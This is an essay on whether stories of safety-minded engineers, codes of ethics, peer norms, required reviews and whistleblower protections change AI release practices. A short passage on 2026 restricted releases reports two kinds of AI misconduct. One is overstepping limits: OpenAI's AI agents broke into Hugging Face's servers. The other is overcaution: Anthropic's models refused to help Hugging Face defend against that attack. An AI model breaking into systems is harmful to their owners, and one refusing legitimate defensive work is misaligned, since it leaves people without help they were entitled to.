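Both projects aimed to bring people into safety research, not to make them more careful in their usual work. A professor who starts an alignment project after a call counts as a success, even if she releases her next medical model exactly as she did the last. Conversations about her own release might do more to change it, but neither project set out to hold them.

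Gates also helped to run a pilot study of what ML researchers like to read. Twenty-eight researchers who had published at leading conferences rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. They preferred technical pieces written by and for ML researchers, and blog posts by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. An essay by the analyst Ajeya Cotra and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came last, although people already committed to AI safety tend to admire both. The participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence.

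The same 28 people saw all eight items in the same order, so the early ones may have affected how they judged the later ones. A talk by Gates came second overall. The popular pieces also said less about human extinction than the unpopular ones, so readers may have preferred the milder message. Nobody measured what the participants did afterwards. None of the eight items was an engineer's story, but the study mildly supports choosing a technical one by a fellow ML researcher, whom readers should also find more relatable.

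### From noticing a risk to acting on it

The evidence is strongest for effects on noticing harms. Nahar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both randomly assigned people to materials and found large differences in how many harms participants listed. But participants in both studies had been asked to look for harms. Before building their tool, Wang and colleagues spoke to ten people who wrote prompts, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them. A story is more likely to help the medicines researcher if it comes with a question about her own model.

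The programmer who came to accept the idea of bias in generated code clearly changed their mind, and half of Gates's interviewees said their beliefs had shifted. But participants can list a harm without believing it matters. Someone might write that parents could give children the wrong dose because they have to list harms on a form, and privately think no parent would be so foolish. Neither of the experiments that counted harms checked whether participants thought the harms they listed mattered.

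Evidence is mixed on whether these tools help people decide what to do. Some people who tried Wang and colleagues' tool thought of remedies without being asked, such as letting people appeal when the program removed their comments. One wondered whether the feature was worth building at all. Others became anxious because they had a long list of harms and no idea how to prevent them. One warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", and that using it up on warnings might displace more useful work. Tang and colleagues' system suggests remedies, and seven of their 21 participants said the combination of scenarios and remedies was the most helpful part.

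A story about an engineer could also give the researcher a remedy to copy. It might describe a developer who found a gap like the one in the medicines model, wrote 50 test questions with a paediatrician and postponed the release by a week. A checklist of remedies might work just as well and take less time to read, so a fair trial would have to compare the two.

The only evidence on whether practitioners followed through is their own reports. The 15 percent in Gates's survey is more trustworthy because nearly everyone replied, but the six accounts collected by Nahar and colleagues give more detail about what changed. Asking those six people for a dated test file or a copy of the new labelling rules would not have been difficult.

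None of these studies measured whether an organisation accepted a change that required it to give something up. Nahar and colleagues' participants mostly described improvements to data, filters and labelling, which a small team can often make without asking anyone. None described postponing a release, which usually requires support from management.

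## Codes of ethics and the expectations of peers

Before asking to postpone Friday's release, the researcher with the medicines model will probably wonder what her colleagues would think. They might agree that she obviously has to test children's doses, or think she is making a fuss. Her professional society may also have a code of ethics that includes a duty to avoid harm. Both the code and her colleagues' views are professional norms, but they could affect her decision in different ways.

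A written code of ethics gives a researcher something to point to when a manager objects. It only helps if she remembers it and sees that it applies, and a general instruction to avoid harm doesn't mention age groups. Colleagues' expectations can be much more specific. If everyone in her lab reports results by age, she will do the same without thinking of it as ethics, and if she leaves out the results for children, somebody will ask about them. But if everyone puts a model online the day the paper comes out, she will learn to do that too, regardless of what is in the code.

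### Testing a code on developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text.

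Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each describing a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. One vignette resembled the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo before joining a competitor. Participants could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had the code of ethics chose the hard drive, as did six of the 56 who didn't. Among the students, none of the 29 who had the code of ethics chose the hard drive, and one of the 34 who didn't have it did.

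The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' responses to any of the 11 vignettes. The result did not change when the team excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description.

So showing developers a code once, just before a decision, probably doesn't change their answers dramatically, though it could have a smaller effect. Nearly everyone rejected the hard drive with or without the code, so there was little room for improvement. Other vignettes divided people more evenly, but the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more among the professionals. In one vignette about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals with the code and 50 percent of those without it chose the same option. A 21-point gap in one of 11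 vignettes could easily be due to chance, but an effect that large would matter if it were real.

The comparison group had also just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

We can also infer little from this result about codes that are enforced. A doctor who seriously breaks a professional code can lose the right to practise, whereas a developer can work for a lifetime without joining the ACM. A code might also work slowly, by influencing what a team asks about in every review until people no longer think of it as a rule, and a single questionnaire can't detect that. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies, mostly from business, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they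 had a code, and two that found no effect.

### The students who remembered Volkswagen

Another vignette in the same study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an official inspection. Some Volkswagen engineers had objected to management but had not gone to the authorities. After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Unexpectedly, none of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had agreed to build the cheating software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had agreed, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.013).

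McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their own decisions with well-known scandals might work where a code of ethics does not. But they did not control which students knew about the Volkswagen fraud, and students who follow the news may be more careful in general. The question about Volkswagen also came last, so a student who had just agreed to build similar software might have preferred not to mention the fraud.

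The Volkswagen story was almost identical to the vignette, so students who knew it could guess how cheating would end. Even if it did change their answers, it might not have helped them with a different problem, such as a medicines model with no tests on children. They may also have remembered the company's enormous losses rather than the engineers who objected, in which case it worked as a harm story. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned Volkswagen, so their answers can't settle the matter. Forty-two of them were willing to build the software.

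### What computer scientists pick up from each other

Do and colleagues' interviews with 20 computer scientists show what can happen when everyone accepts a norm in principle. The team chose ten professors and ten PhD students or postdocs in applied research whose systems the public used or might use. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and nine had released something to the public. Eighteen could recall their own work having unintended consequences.

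Even so, ten said they spent too little time thinking about such consequences, and four said they spent none. The interviewees considered them when a grant, ethics board or conference form required it, or when a colleague happened to raise a concern. Thirteen described changing later decisions after something went wrong, for instance by consulting an expert or dropping an idea. None had used brainstorming tools, such as decks of cards with questions about a technology's effects.

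They gave several reasons for doing so little, besides thinking that their own projects were harmless or that an ethics board would catch problems. Some thought that research meant to do good needed less scrutiny. Others did not know how to scrutinize their work. One wanted guidance on how much testing is enough before releasing a public demo, which is the same problem the medicines researcher had. Many said that thinking about consequences conflicted with publishing quickly. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for a US intelligence agency to spy on people, and had accepted this as part of the reason the project was funded.

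Junior and senior researchers also relied on each other. Several students expected their advisers to have spotted any problems, and one said that people who spend long enough in a field learn its norms implicitly. Several professors believed ethics courses had prepared their students to handle such problems. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they could let the medicines model go online without anyone having asked about children. With only 20 interviews, we can't say how common this is. The admissions are fairly believable, since people rarely invent a failure to do something they consider important.

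A story about one careful engineer might not help here if it leads each group to admire the other's supposed diligence. A story that showed who asked whether the work had been checked would be more useful. For example, a student might ask her adviser whether anyone had checked the children's doses, and he might realise he had assumed she had checked them.

### An attempt to create a norm

In February 2019, OpenAI tried to start a new norm. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version, with some code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. The company called this an experiment, admitted that it might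 be wrong, and hoped it would become a case study for other researchers.

It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model in November. This "staged release" was meant to give people time to study each version before the next came out.

Some researchers mocked the decision. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had become dangerous because it beat the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with people involved and explains part of the hostility. A lab that calls its own model dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and many academics already thought that company labs took too much credit. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse released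 models.

The plan could work only if others who could build a similar model also waited. Five of them had to decide what to do.

| Who built the model | What they did in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Withheld the largest version from the public until September, but emailed it to researchers who asked | Did not want to "rub people the wrong way" |
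| Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | Announced a release, then cancelled it | Wanted to support a norm of caution |
| NVIDIA, a chip company | Published code but not the model | Wanted to avoid bad publicity, according to someone at OpenAI |
| Two graduate students at Brown University | Released the model in August | Thought that copying GPT-2 was too easy for withholding it to work |
| Salesforce, a software company | Released the model in September | Wanted others to be able to check the research and study defences |

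Shevlane calls the result a partial success. About four to seven months passed before someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2.

The Washington team is the clearest example of peer approval affecting a release. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, was not worried about releasing his team's model, and he thought OpenAI was doing harm by keeping its own model from researchers who could study defences. He held back because other researchers were worried. Most engineer stories are meant to convince people of a danger, but he didn't need to be convinced of one. The effect was limited, because his team published the training code and checked requests for the model with little more than a Google search of the sender's name.

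The attention also made some people more discreet. The Brown students trained their model with free computing time from Google. One of them told Shevlane that the Google team was happy to help but wanted a quiet release, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. Embarrassing researchers who break a norm may change what researchers announce more than what they do.

### The student who changed his mind

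Leahy's decision is itself a story about an engineer, and it shows how hard it is to tell why someone acted. In June 2019 he announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would release his copy on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. People from OpenAI talked to him for about an hour and explained how propagandists might use such a model. He found them friendly and learned from them, but still leaned towards releasing his copy.

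Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation he admired. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that it was important for researchers to be used to waiting by the time somebody built something much more dangerous. Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that he did not want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm, so he was partly thinking about the story others might tell about him.

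Online commenters on the decision in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* disagreed about what had persuaded him. One thought he would have released the model out of spite if the same argument had come with insults, and that he took it seriously because people he respected had paid attention to him. Another replied that an hour with friendly people from a famous company had not been enough to persuade him, and that his written reasons made sense. Both could be right, since an argument from someone a person admires offers reasons and also indicates what the admired person would approve of.

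Leahy's model turned out weaker than even the small version OpenAI had already released. He still thought it might save somebody some computing time, but wrote in an *Addendum* to his technical write-up that releasing it would undermine his message in any case. A teacher can use him as an example of someone who asked for criticism and changed his mind, but it would be wrong to say that he kept a dangerous model from the public.

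It is also unclear whether OpenAI's caution prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know about every threat. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019, comparing OpenAI's caution to an investor being right about the future but wrong about the timing. By 2024, anyone could train a similar model for about $20.

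### Restricted releases in 2026

Leading developers now routinely hold back some of their most capable models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially gave the model only to a group of technology companies. By November the company had a regular system for restricting access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations working on cyberdefence or the life sciences can use Mythos 5.2. Everyone else can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses.

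OpenAI made a similar choice in September for its Astra model, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step human guidance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would get the model's full hacking abilities at first. OpenAI had also delayed the model by some weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

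These limits have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Hugging Face had already run into this problem. Forlini reports that when the company tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack, the models refused to help, so it turned to an openly available Chinese model. Developers don't all follow the same norm, and in this case that difference helped the defenders.

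Factors other than the GPT-2 experiment could explain these practices. The new models can do things that GPT-2 could not, OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw one of its models for a time. Both companies also make money by selling access, which is easier if nobody can download the model. The continuity may also come from a few people rather than from the field. Clark and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, both helped write the 2019 announcement.

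The current practice is still a useful precedent for the medicines researcher. If she lets a few hospitals use the model before the public can, nobody can easily accuse her of inventing an odd precaution. She would have to keep the model on her own server or trust the hospitals not to share it.

### Whom researchers hold responsible

Recent surveys suggest that most AI researchers accept some responsibility for what happens after a release, so a story about a careful engineer may not meet strong resistance. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), two thirds of the 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in summer 2024 agreed that the creators of an AI system should have to answer for its effects on the world. In a smaller survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent agreed that technical researchers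 should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

The larger survey's answers may be too favourable. The team invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4 percent of them, and researchers who care about responsibility were probably more likely to reply. Over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are weaker evidence about the companies that build the largest models.

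The wording also lets people agree without accepting responsibility themselves. A professor could agree that "people who create AI systems" are responsible and be thinking of OpenAI. When asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter of the respondents named some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use by others. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour" in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how people use the results. They also found signs that researchers don't consider the technology morally neutral.

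Developers interviewed in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) were similarly divided. Some said responsibility was spread across so many contributors that it was hard to assign. Others called on their peers to accept it, and one argued that developers can't blame a model's faults on its data.

None of these results shows what researchers think their colleagues expect, and a norm depends on those beliefs. Everyone in a lab might privately want to test the medicines model on children but stay silent because nobody else has mentioned it. In that case, a researcher there needs to learn that the others share her view.

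### When a story shows what peers approve of

A story could show a researcher what her peers respect if it includes the reaction of the engineer's colleagues. Suppose an engineer postpones a release, her team thanks her, and a rival lab copies her test. The reader learns that people in her field respect this kind of delay. One researcher interviewed by Do and colleagues wanted the community to highlight influential, award-winning papers that discuss ethics well. Other authors could learn from such a paper how to write about consequences, and from its award that their peers value doing so.

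The same mechanism can make a story discourage readers from objecting. If the engineer's colleagues avoid her, readers may conclude that their own colleagues wouldn't support an objection either. Calling the engineer a lone hero also implies that most people in her position would have kept quiet. That may be true, but emphasising it could lead readers who take their cues from most people to keep quiet too.

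A story can also fail because colleagues treat the subject as out of place. A team hurrying to finish a paper may take a story about Challenger as a distraction, or as an accusation that their work is dangerous. One student told Do and colleagues that presenting a project to the lab doesn't necessarily invite people to talk about its consequences. McNamara and colleagues tried to collect dilemmas by interviewing software engineering researchers, but some seemed uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions face to face, so the team took most of its examples from online forums and an earlier study. People who avoid the subject in a private interview are unlikely to bring it up at a lab meeting.

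This suggests that the story's effect depends on who tells it and who else hears it. If the medicines researcher reads it alone, she learns what one engineer did but nothing about her own lab. If her supervisor tells it at a meeting and then asks whether anyone sees a similar gap in the current project, everyone learns that the question is welcome. The supervisor might get the same result by asking the question without the story, or by mentioning that two thirds of AI researchers in a large survey thought creators should be responsible for their systems. Nobody seems to have compared these options.

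## Incentives, required reviews and protection for those who object

Even if everyone in the lab agrees that the medicines model needs a test on children's doses, the lab may put it online without one if the grant runs out on Friday or the company pays bonuses for launches. Employers, funders and governments can change these pressures directly, whether or not anyone hears a story, by rewarding careful work, requiring a review before release, or protecting people who object.

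### From volunteers to job titles

Deng and colleagues give the best overview of what companies have tried, reviewing 161 studies of responsible AI work published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, that work mostly depended on volunteers. Some developers discovered biases "by happenstance", and others raised them in conversations around the water cooler. In one study, organisations told staff to respond to public scandals, and preferably avoid them, instead of looking for harmful biases.

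Studies from 2023 onwards describe regular fairness tests, oversight boards and jobs such as AI ethics specialist more often than earlier ones. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards an employee's performance targets. This gives a researcher a reason to record that her tests left out children, even if the subject doesn't interest her.

Law and company policy seem to have contributed to the change. European practitioners often said they had learned about responsible AI through the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, while those in the US and UK more often mentioned company policies and public debate. Some companies hired staff and wrote policies because they expected new laws. Deng and colleagues list four arguments that practitioners think could persuade managers to support responsible AI work: it can take less effort, it has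 long-term benefits, customers want it, and the law requires it or soon will. The list does not include inspiring examples, though probably few of the studies asked about them.

More than 120 of the papers report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of people and time, particularly at startups, and some staff burn out. More than 120 papers also report that practitioners lack the necessary knowledge. Many practitioners in one study lacked statistical knowledge that a story about a brave engineer would not have given them. They ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding the measures, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

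The shift towards formal roles is probably real, but the evidence for it is indirect. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most researchers in 2024 spoke to different people from those interviewed in 2019, and a company with an ethics specialist may be more willing to let researchers in. One study avoided part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take ethics more seriously. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Most of the studies focus on traditional machine learning, such as systems that make predictions, rather than systems that generate text or images. The review calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is a good guide to what staff say gets in their way,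 but it can't show whether formal roles make products safer.

### Two reviews of machine learning research

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About one paper in ten effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The organisers allowed this for work with no foreseeable application, and a quarter of the theory papers opted out, compared with 2 percent of papers on applications.

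Some authors went much further. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, had a 4,337-word statement on subjects including misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of its authors worked mainly on that analysis. But statements generally used more positive words than negative ones. A word count is a crude measure, since an author can promise a medical breakthrough without calling it good. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and similarly found that some authors ignored harms, denied there were any, or mentioned them only briefly.

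Authors had little reason to write better statements, because NeurIPS had said it would not reject a paper solely over its statement. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. More than three quarters of those 37 believed the statements had not affected decisions on papers, and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Another expected the statements to become "pro forma" as authors took inspiration from previous years. Others valued being made to think about the effects of their research. The survey was small and open to anyone online, so its percentages are rough, but they are consistent with how short the statements were.

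NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. One question was whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), the new rules also allowed the conference to reject papers on ethical grounds. Jessica (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, quotes the 2023 version, in which the question about negative impacts applied only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". The medicines researcher could truthfully answer yes after writing one sentence about criminals misusing her model.

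None of these analyses compared projects before and after the requirement, so we don't know whether it changed anyone's data, tests or release. A large effect seems unlikely, because most authors probably wrote their statements when their experiments were nearly finished. A researcher who realises two days before the deadline that her tests omit children can say so in the paper, but she probably can't find a paediatrician to write new tests in time.

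Stanford's Ethics and Society Review takes place much earlier. Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021), who run it, describe its first year in *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Researchers who applied to a major AI grant programme at the university had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel could then ask for changes, and researchers received no funding until they had completed the process. The panel considered 41 proposals that year. Of the researchers surveyed, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

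| | NeurIPS statement, 2020 | Stanford review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When submitting a paper | Before receiving a grant |
| Cost of a poor answer | Very little | A delay in funding |
| Response | Perhaps a comment from a reviewer | Feedback from a panel |
| Evidence of changed projects | None | 58 percent reported an influence on design |

The Stanford figure is encouraging, particularly because it concerns the researchers' own projects. But an influence on design could mean anything from a new dataset to an extra meeting with a colleague. The same team ran the review and the survey, and researchers who hoped to apply again may have wanted to sound appreciative. The survey had no comparison group of researchers who wrote down the risks but got no feedback. Because the two reviews differ in timing, penalty and feedback, we can't tell which of these matters most.

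### Changing conduct without changing minds

A story can affect a release only if the researcher comes to believe that a risk matters and decides to act on it. A required review can work even if neither happens. If hospitals refuse to use a medicines model without separate results for children, a researcher who wants hospitals to use her model will produce those results, even if she thinks the test is a waste of time. The rule also applies to researchers who would never choose to read about ethics, and it still applies after the colleague who first worried about children has left.

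Required reviews are weak when reviewers see only a form and not the work it describes, which is usually the case. Filling in the form takes less time than running the test it asks about, so a busy team learns which answers pass and copies them next time. A reviewer with 40 forms to read in an afternoon can't easily tell a careful answer from a copied one, and asking questions would delay her colleagues. After a few years almost everyone passes, and the completed forms may reassure managers that somebody has checked the work.

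Deng and colleagues found practitioners who feared that their own reviews were becoming box-ticking. Organisations in finance, healthcare and human resources often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. The law can make this worse. The review cites research on US antidiscrimination law, whose vague requirements led companies to set up personnel procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence that a company had taken care, even when its practices had not changed.

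Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask organisations to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk. A reviewer of the medicines model could ask for the test file, then try ten questions about children's doses that the researcher had not seen. The reviewer would also need the authority to stop the release. Such a review takes more time than reading a form, so it makes most sense for systems that could seriously hurt someone.

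Even a good review covers only the risks that its designers thought of. A rule that requires results by age group will not reveal that a medical model gives dangerous advice to people with kidney disease. A researcher who cares about patients might test for that without being asked, so anything that makes her care is still useful, perhaps including a story.

### Engineers who saw the problem and could not fix it

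A common objection to stories of engineers who raised safety concerns is that they try to motivate people who lack authority. Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers who had concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them. One had to write software that rounded the coordinates of people's homes when deciding whether they could get certain kinds of insurance. He realised that this would wrongly exclude some people, and suggested that the software answer "maybe" for homes close to a boundary. The client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

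Another engineer's boss wanted an app to track employees, most of whom had it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed turning the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. The boss agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

Both engineers had noticed a problem, cared about it, worked out a remedy and spoken up. A story probably would not have helped them, except perhaps with tactics. Others in the study felt unable to go that far because they had families to support or feared a bad reference. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on US work visas often have to find another job very quickly or leave the country.

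*A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) presents the survey that IT Brew reported on, which covered 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in 2024. Miklian and Hoelscher asked what developers would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that someone could use to spy on citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would build it anyway, and 26 percent said they would refuse or escalate the matter. Separately, 81 percent said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder had at least a fair amount of influence on the company's products.

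The sample was not random and the question was hypothetical, but 26 percent is less discouraging than it sounds. If each member of a team of five independently had a 26 percent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would object would be 78 percent. That figure is probably too high, because colleagues take cues from each other and the Amsterdam students showed how much people can overestimate their willingness to resist authority. One objection may also achieve nothing, as the engineer with the insurance software found.

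The engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed also had some successes. One reported a possible fault in simulations of construction cranes when several serious accidents had made everybody nervous. The company investigated and found a data entry error. An ML researcher who worried about software that would identify people from photographs persuaded his managers to build software that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. His main argument was that the team was too small for the harder task. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

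Widder and colleagues found that engineers could resolve bugs more easily than concerns about a whole product, and that concerns about a company's entire business were the hardest to resolve. The medicines researcher wants an extra test and perhaps a week's delay, so her request is closer to that of the engineer with the cranes than to an objection to her employer's entire business. The objection about authority is therefore weaker against a story about adding a test than against one about ending a military contract. The study can't establish how often either kind of request succeeds, because its participants chose to take part and described their own cases.

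Developers may also have more power than they use. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that developers had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. Choosing which patients to include in a test set is one such decision, and a researcher who thinks of adding children can probably do so without asking anyone.

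### Rules also depend on individuals

People who prefer rules to stories still need somebody to propose the rules. Before NeurIPS required impact statements, people had called on ML conferences to do more about ethics. Academics designed the Stanford review and had to get a grant programme to adopt it. The Right to Warn campaign sought stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, and AIWI credits the campaign with influencing a California law.

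One of the engineers surveyed by Widder and colleagues worked at a company where nobody had to work on military software projects. Such a policy helps only if employees are willing to invoke it and their managers honour it.

This suggests telling engineer stories to people who can write rules. If a grant programme manager hears about the missing children's doses and adds a question about untested groups, every later applicant has to answer it. A student who hears the same story can change only her own project. The story could also describe the procedure the engineer put in place, so that readers can copy it. Nobody appears to have tested whether stories lead people to propose better rules, and the resulting rules might only prevent a repeat of the last accident.

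### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

When managers reject a concern, an employee may take it to a regulator or the press. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what drives people to do this and what happens to them. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, so they do not cover today's AI companies.

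At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside other motives. At least a third held a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it outside. AIWI describes a similar pattern among its named AI cases, most of which began with an internal report.

Of the 30 whistleblowers whose cases Beri and Baker reviewed, 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only cases with clear evidence, and the higher one adds those Beri and Baker could not settle. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

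Moral motives were common among the whistleblowers, but the sample contains only people who reported something, and colleagues who stayed silent may have been just as troubled. The data therefore can't show whether stories that strengthen such motives would produce more whistleblowers. Fear of retaliation deterred at least 43 percent of the whistleblowers before they came forward, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. A story about someone who lost her job would confirm both worries.

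Famous cases also differ from ordinary ones. Only 13 percent of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, whereas 16 of the 22 cases published by AIWI are anonymous. People whose names stay hidden rarely become well known, so any collection of famous stories will make public exposure look more common than it is.

Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would offer rewards, protection, anonymity and advice. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the small role of money in their cases doesn't show that rewards fail. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The evidence on whether money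 weakens moral motives is mixed.

Rewards have practical problems too. In 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people, so an AI office would need enough staff to sort useful reports from the rest. A reward based on a penalty also depends on someone having broken a law. If the medicines researcher's employer can legally release a model without testing it on children, there will be no penalty and so no reward.

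### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

| Place | Reports that the law protects | Important gaps |
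|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53, when staff responsible for serious safety risks report them | Most other staff, and ordinary product faults |
| United States | Particular offences, such as breaches of securities law | Dangers that break no relevant law |
| European Union | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Dangers that these laws do not cover |

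SB 53 would not help the medicines researcher. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Wrong doses that harm children one at a time do not qualify. The law also covers only reports made to government authorities or to people inside the company with suitable responsibilities. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, which one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been in contact with. An older California law protects employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation.

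US federal law has no general protection for people who report dangerous AI. An employee may be protected if she tells the SEC that her company misled investors about safety, but may not be if she reports that a lawful product is dangerous. Senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap, but it does not appear to have become law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law to their employer, to an authority or, in some circumstances, to the public. Since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. But the EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until those duties apply, an employee whose company ignores them has no breach of them to report.

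Anyone who tells stories of engineers who raised safety concerns to encourage reporting should explain which reports the law protects where their readers work. A reader who follows an engineer's example and calls a journalist could lose her job and have no legal protection.

### Why Moonshot removed hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, according to The Next Web (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

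This was a real but limited change in design practice. The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without the removal. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

The company's stated reason is plausible. On 4 November it released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for download. After that, it could not recall the copies or stop users from removing safeguards. Taking material out of the training data is one of the few precautions that still have some effect after such a release.

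But Moonshot may have wanted to limit misuse for several reasons. Its managers may have worried about regulators or bad publicity, or followed other developers that were restricting their models' hacking abilities. An engineer may have argued for the change, perhaps with a story in mind. The public account mentions no such engineer and no required review, so it supports only the conclusion that concern about misuse affected the design. Crediting a story would require evidence such as a dated message in which an engineer cites it when proposing the change.

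The cause is much clearer for the Anthropic model that export controls forced off the market, regardless of what the company's staff believed about it. Government orders leave a public record, but a conversation that changes an engineer's mind may not, so anyone who compares the two using published documents will tend to underestimate the conversation's effect.

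## How to test stories against the alternatives

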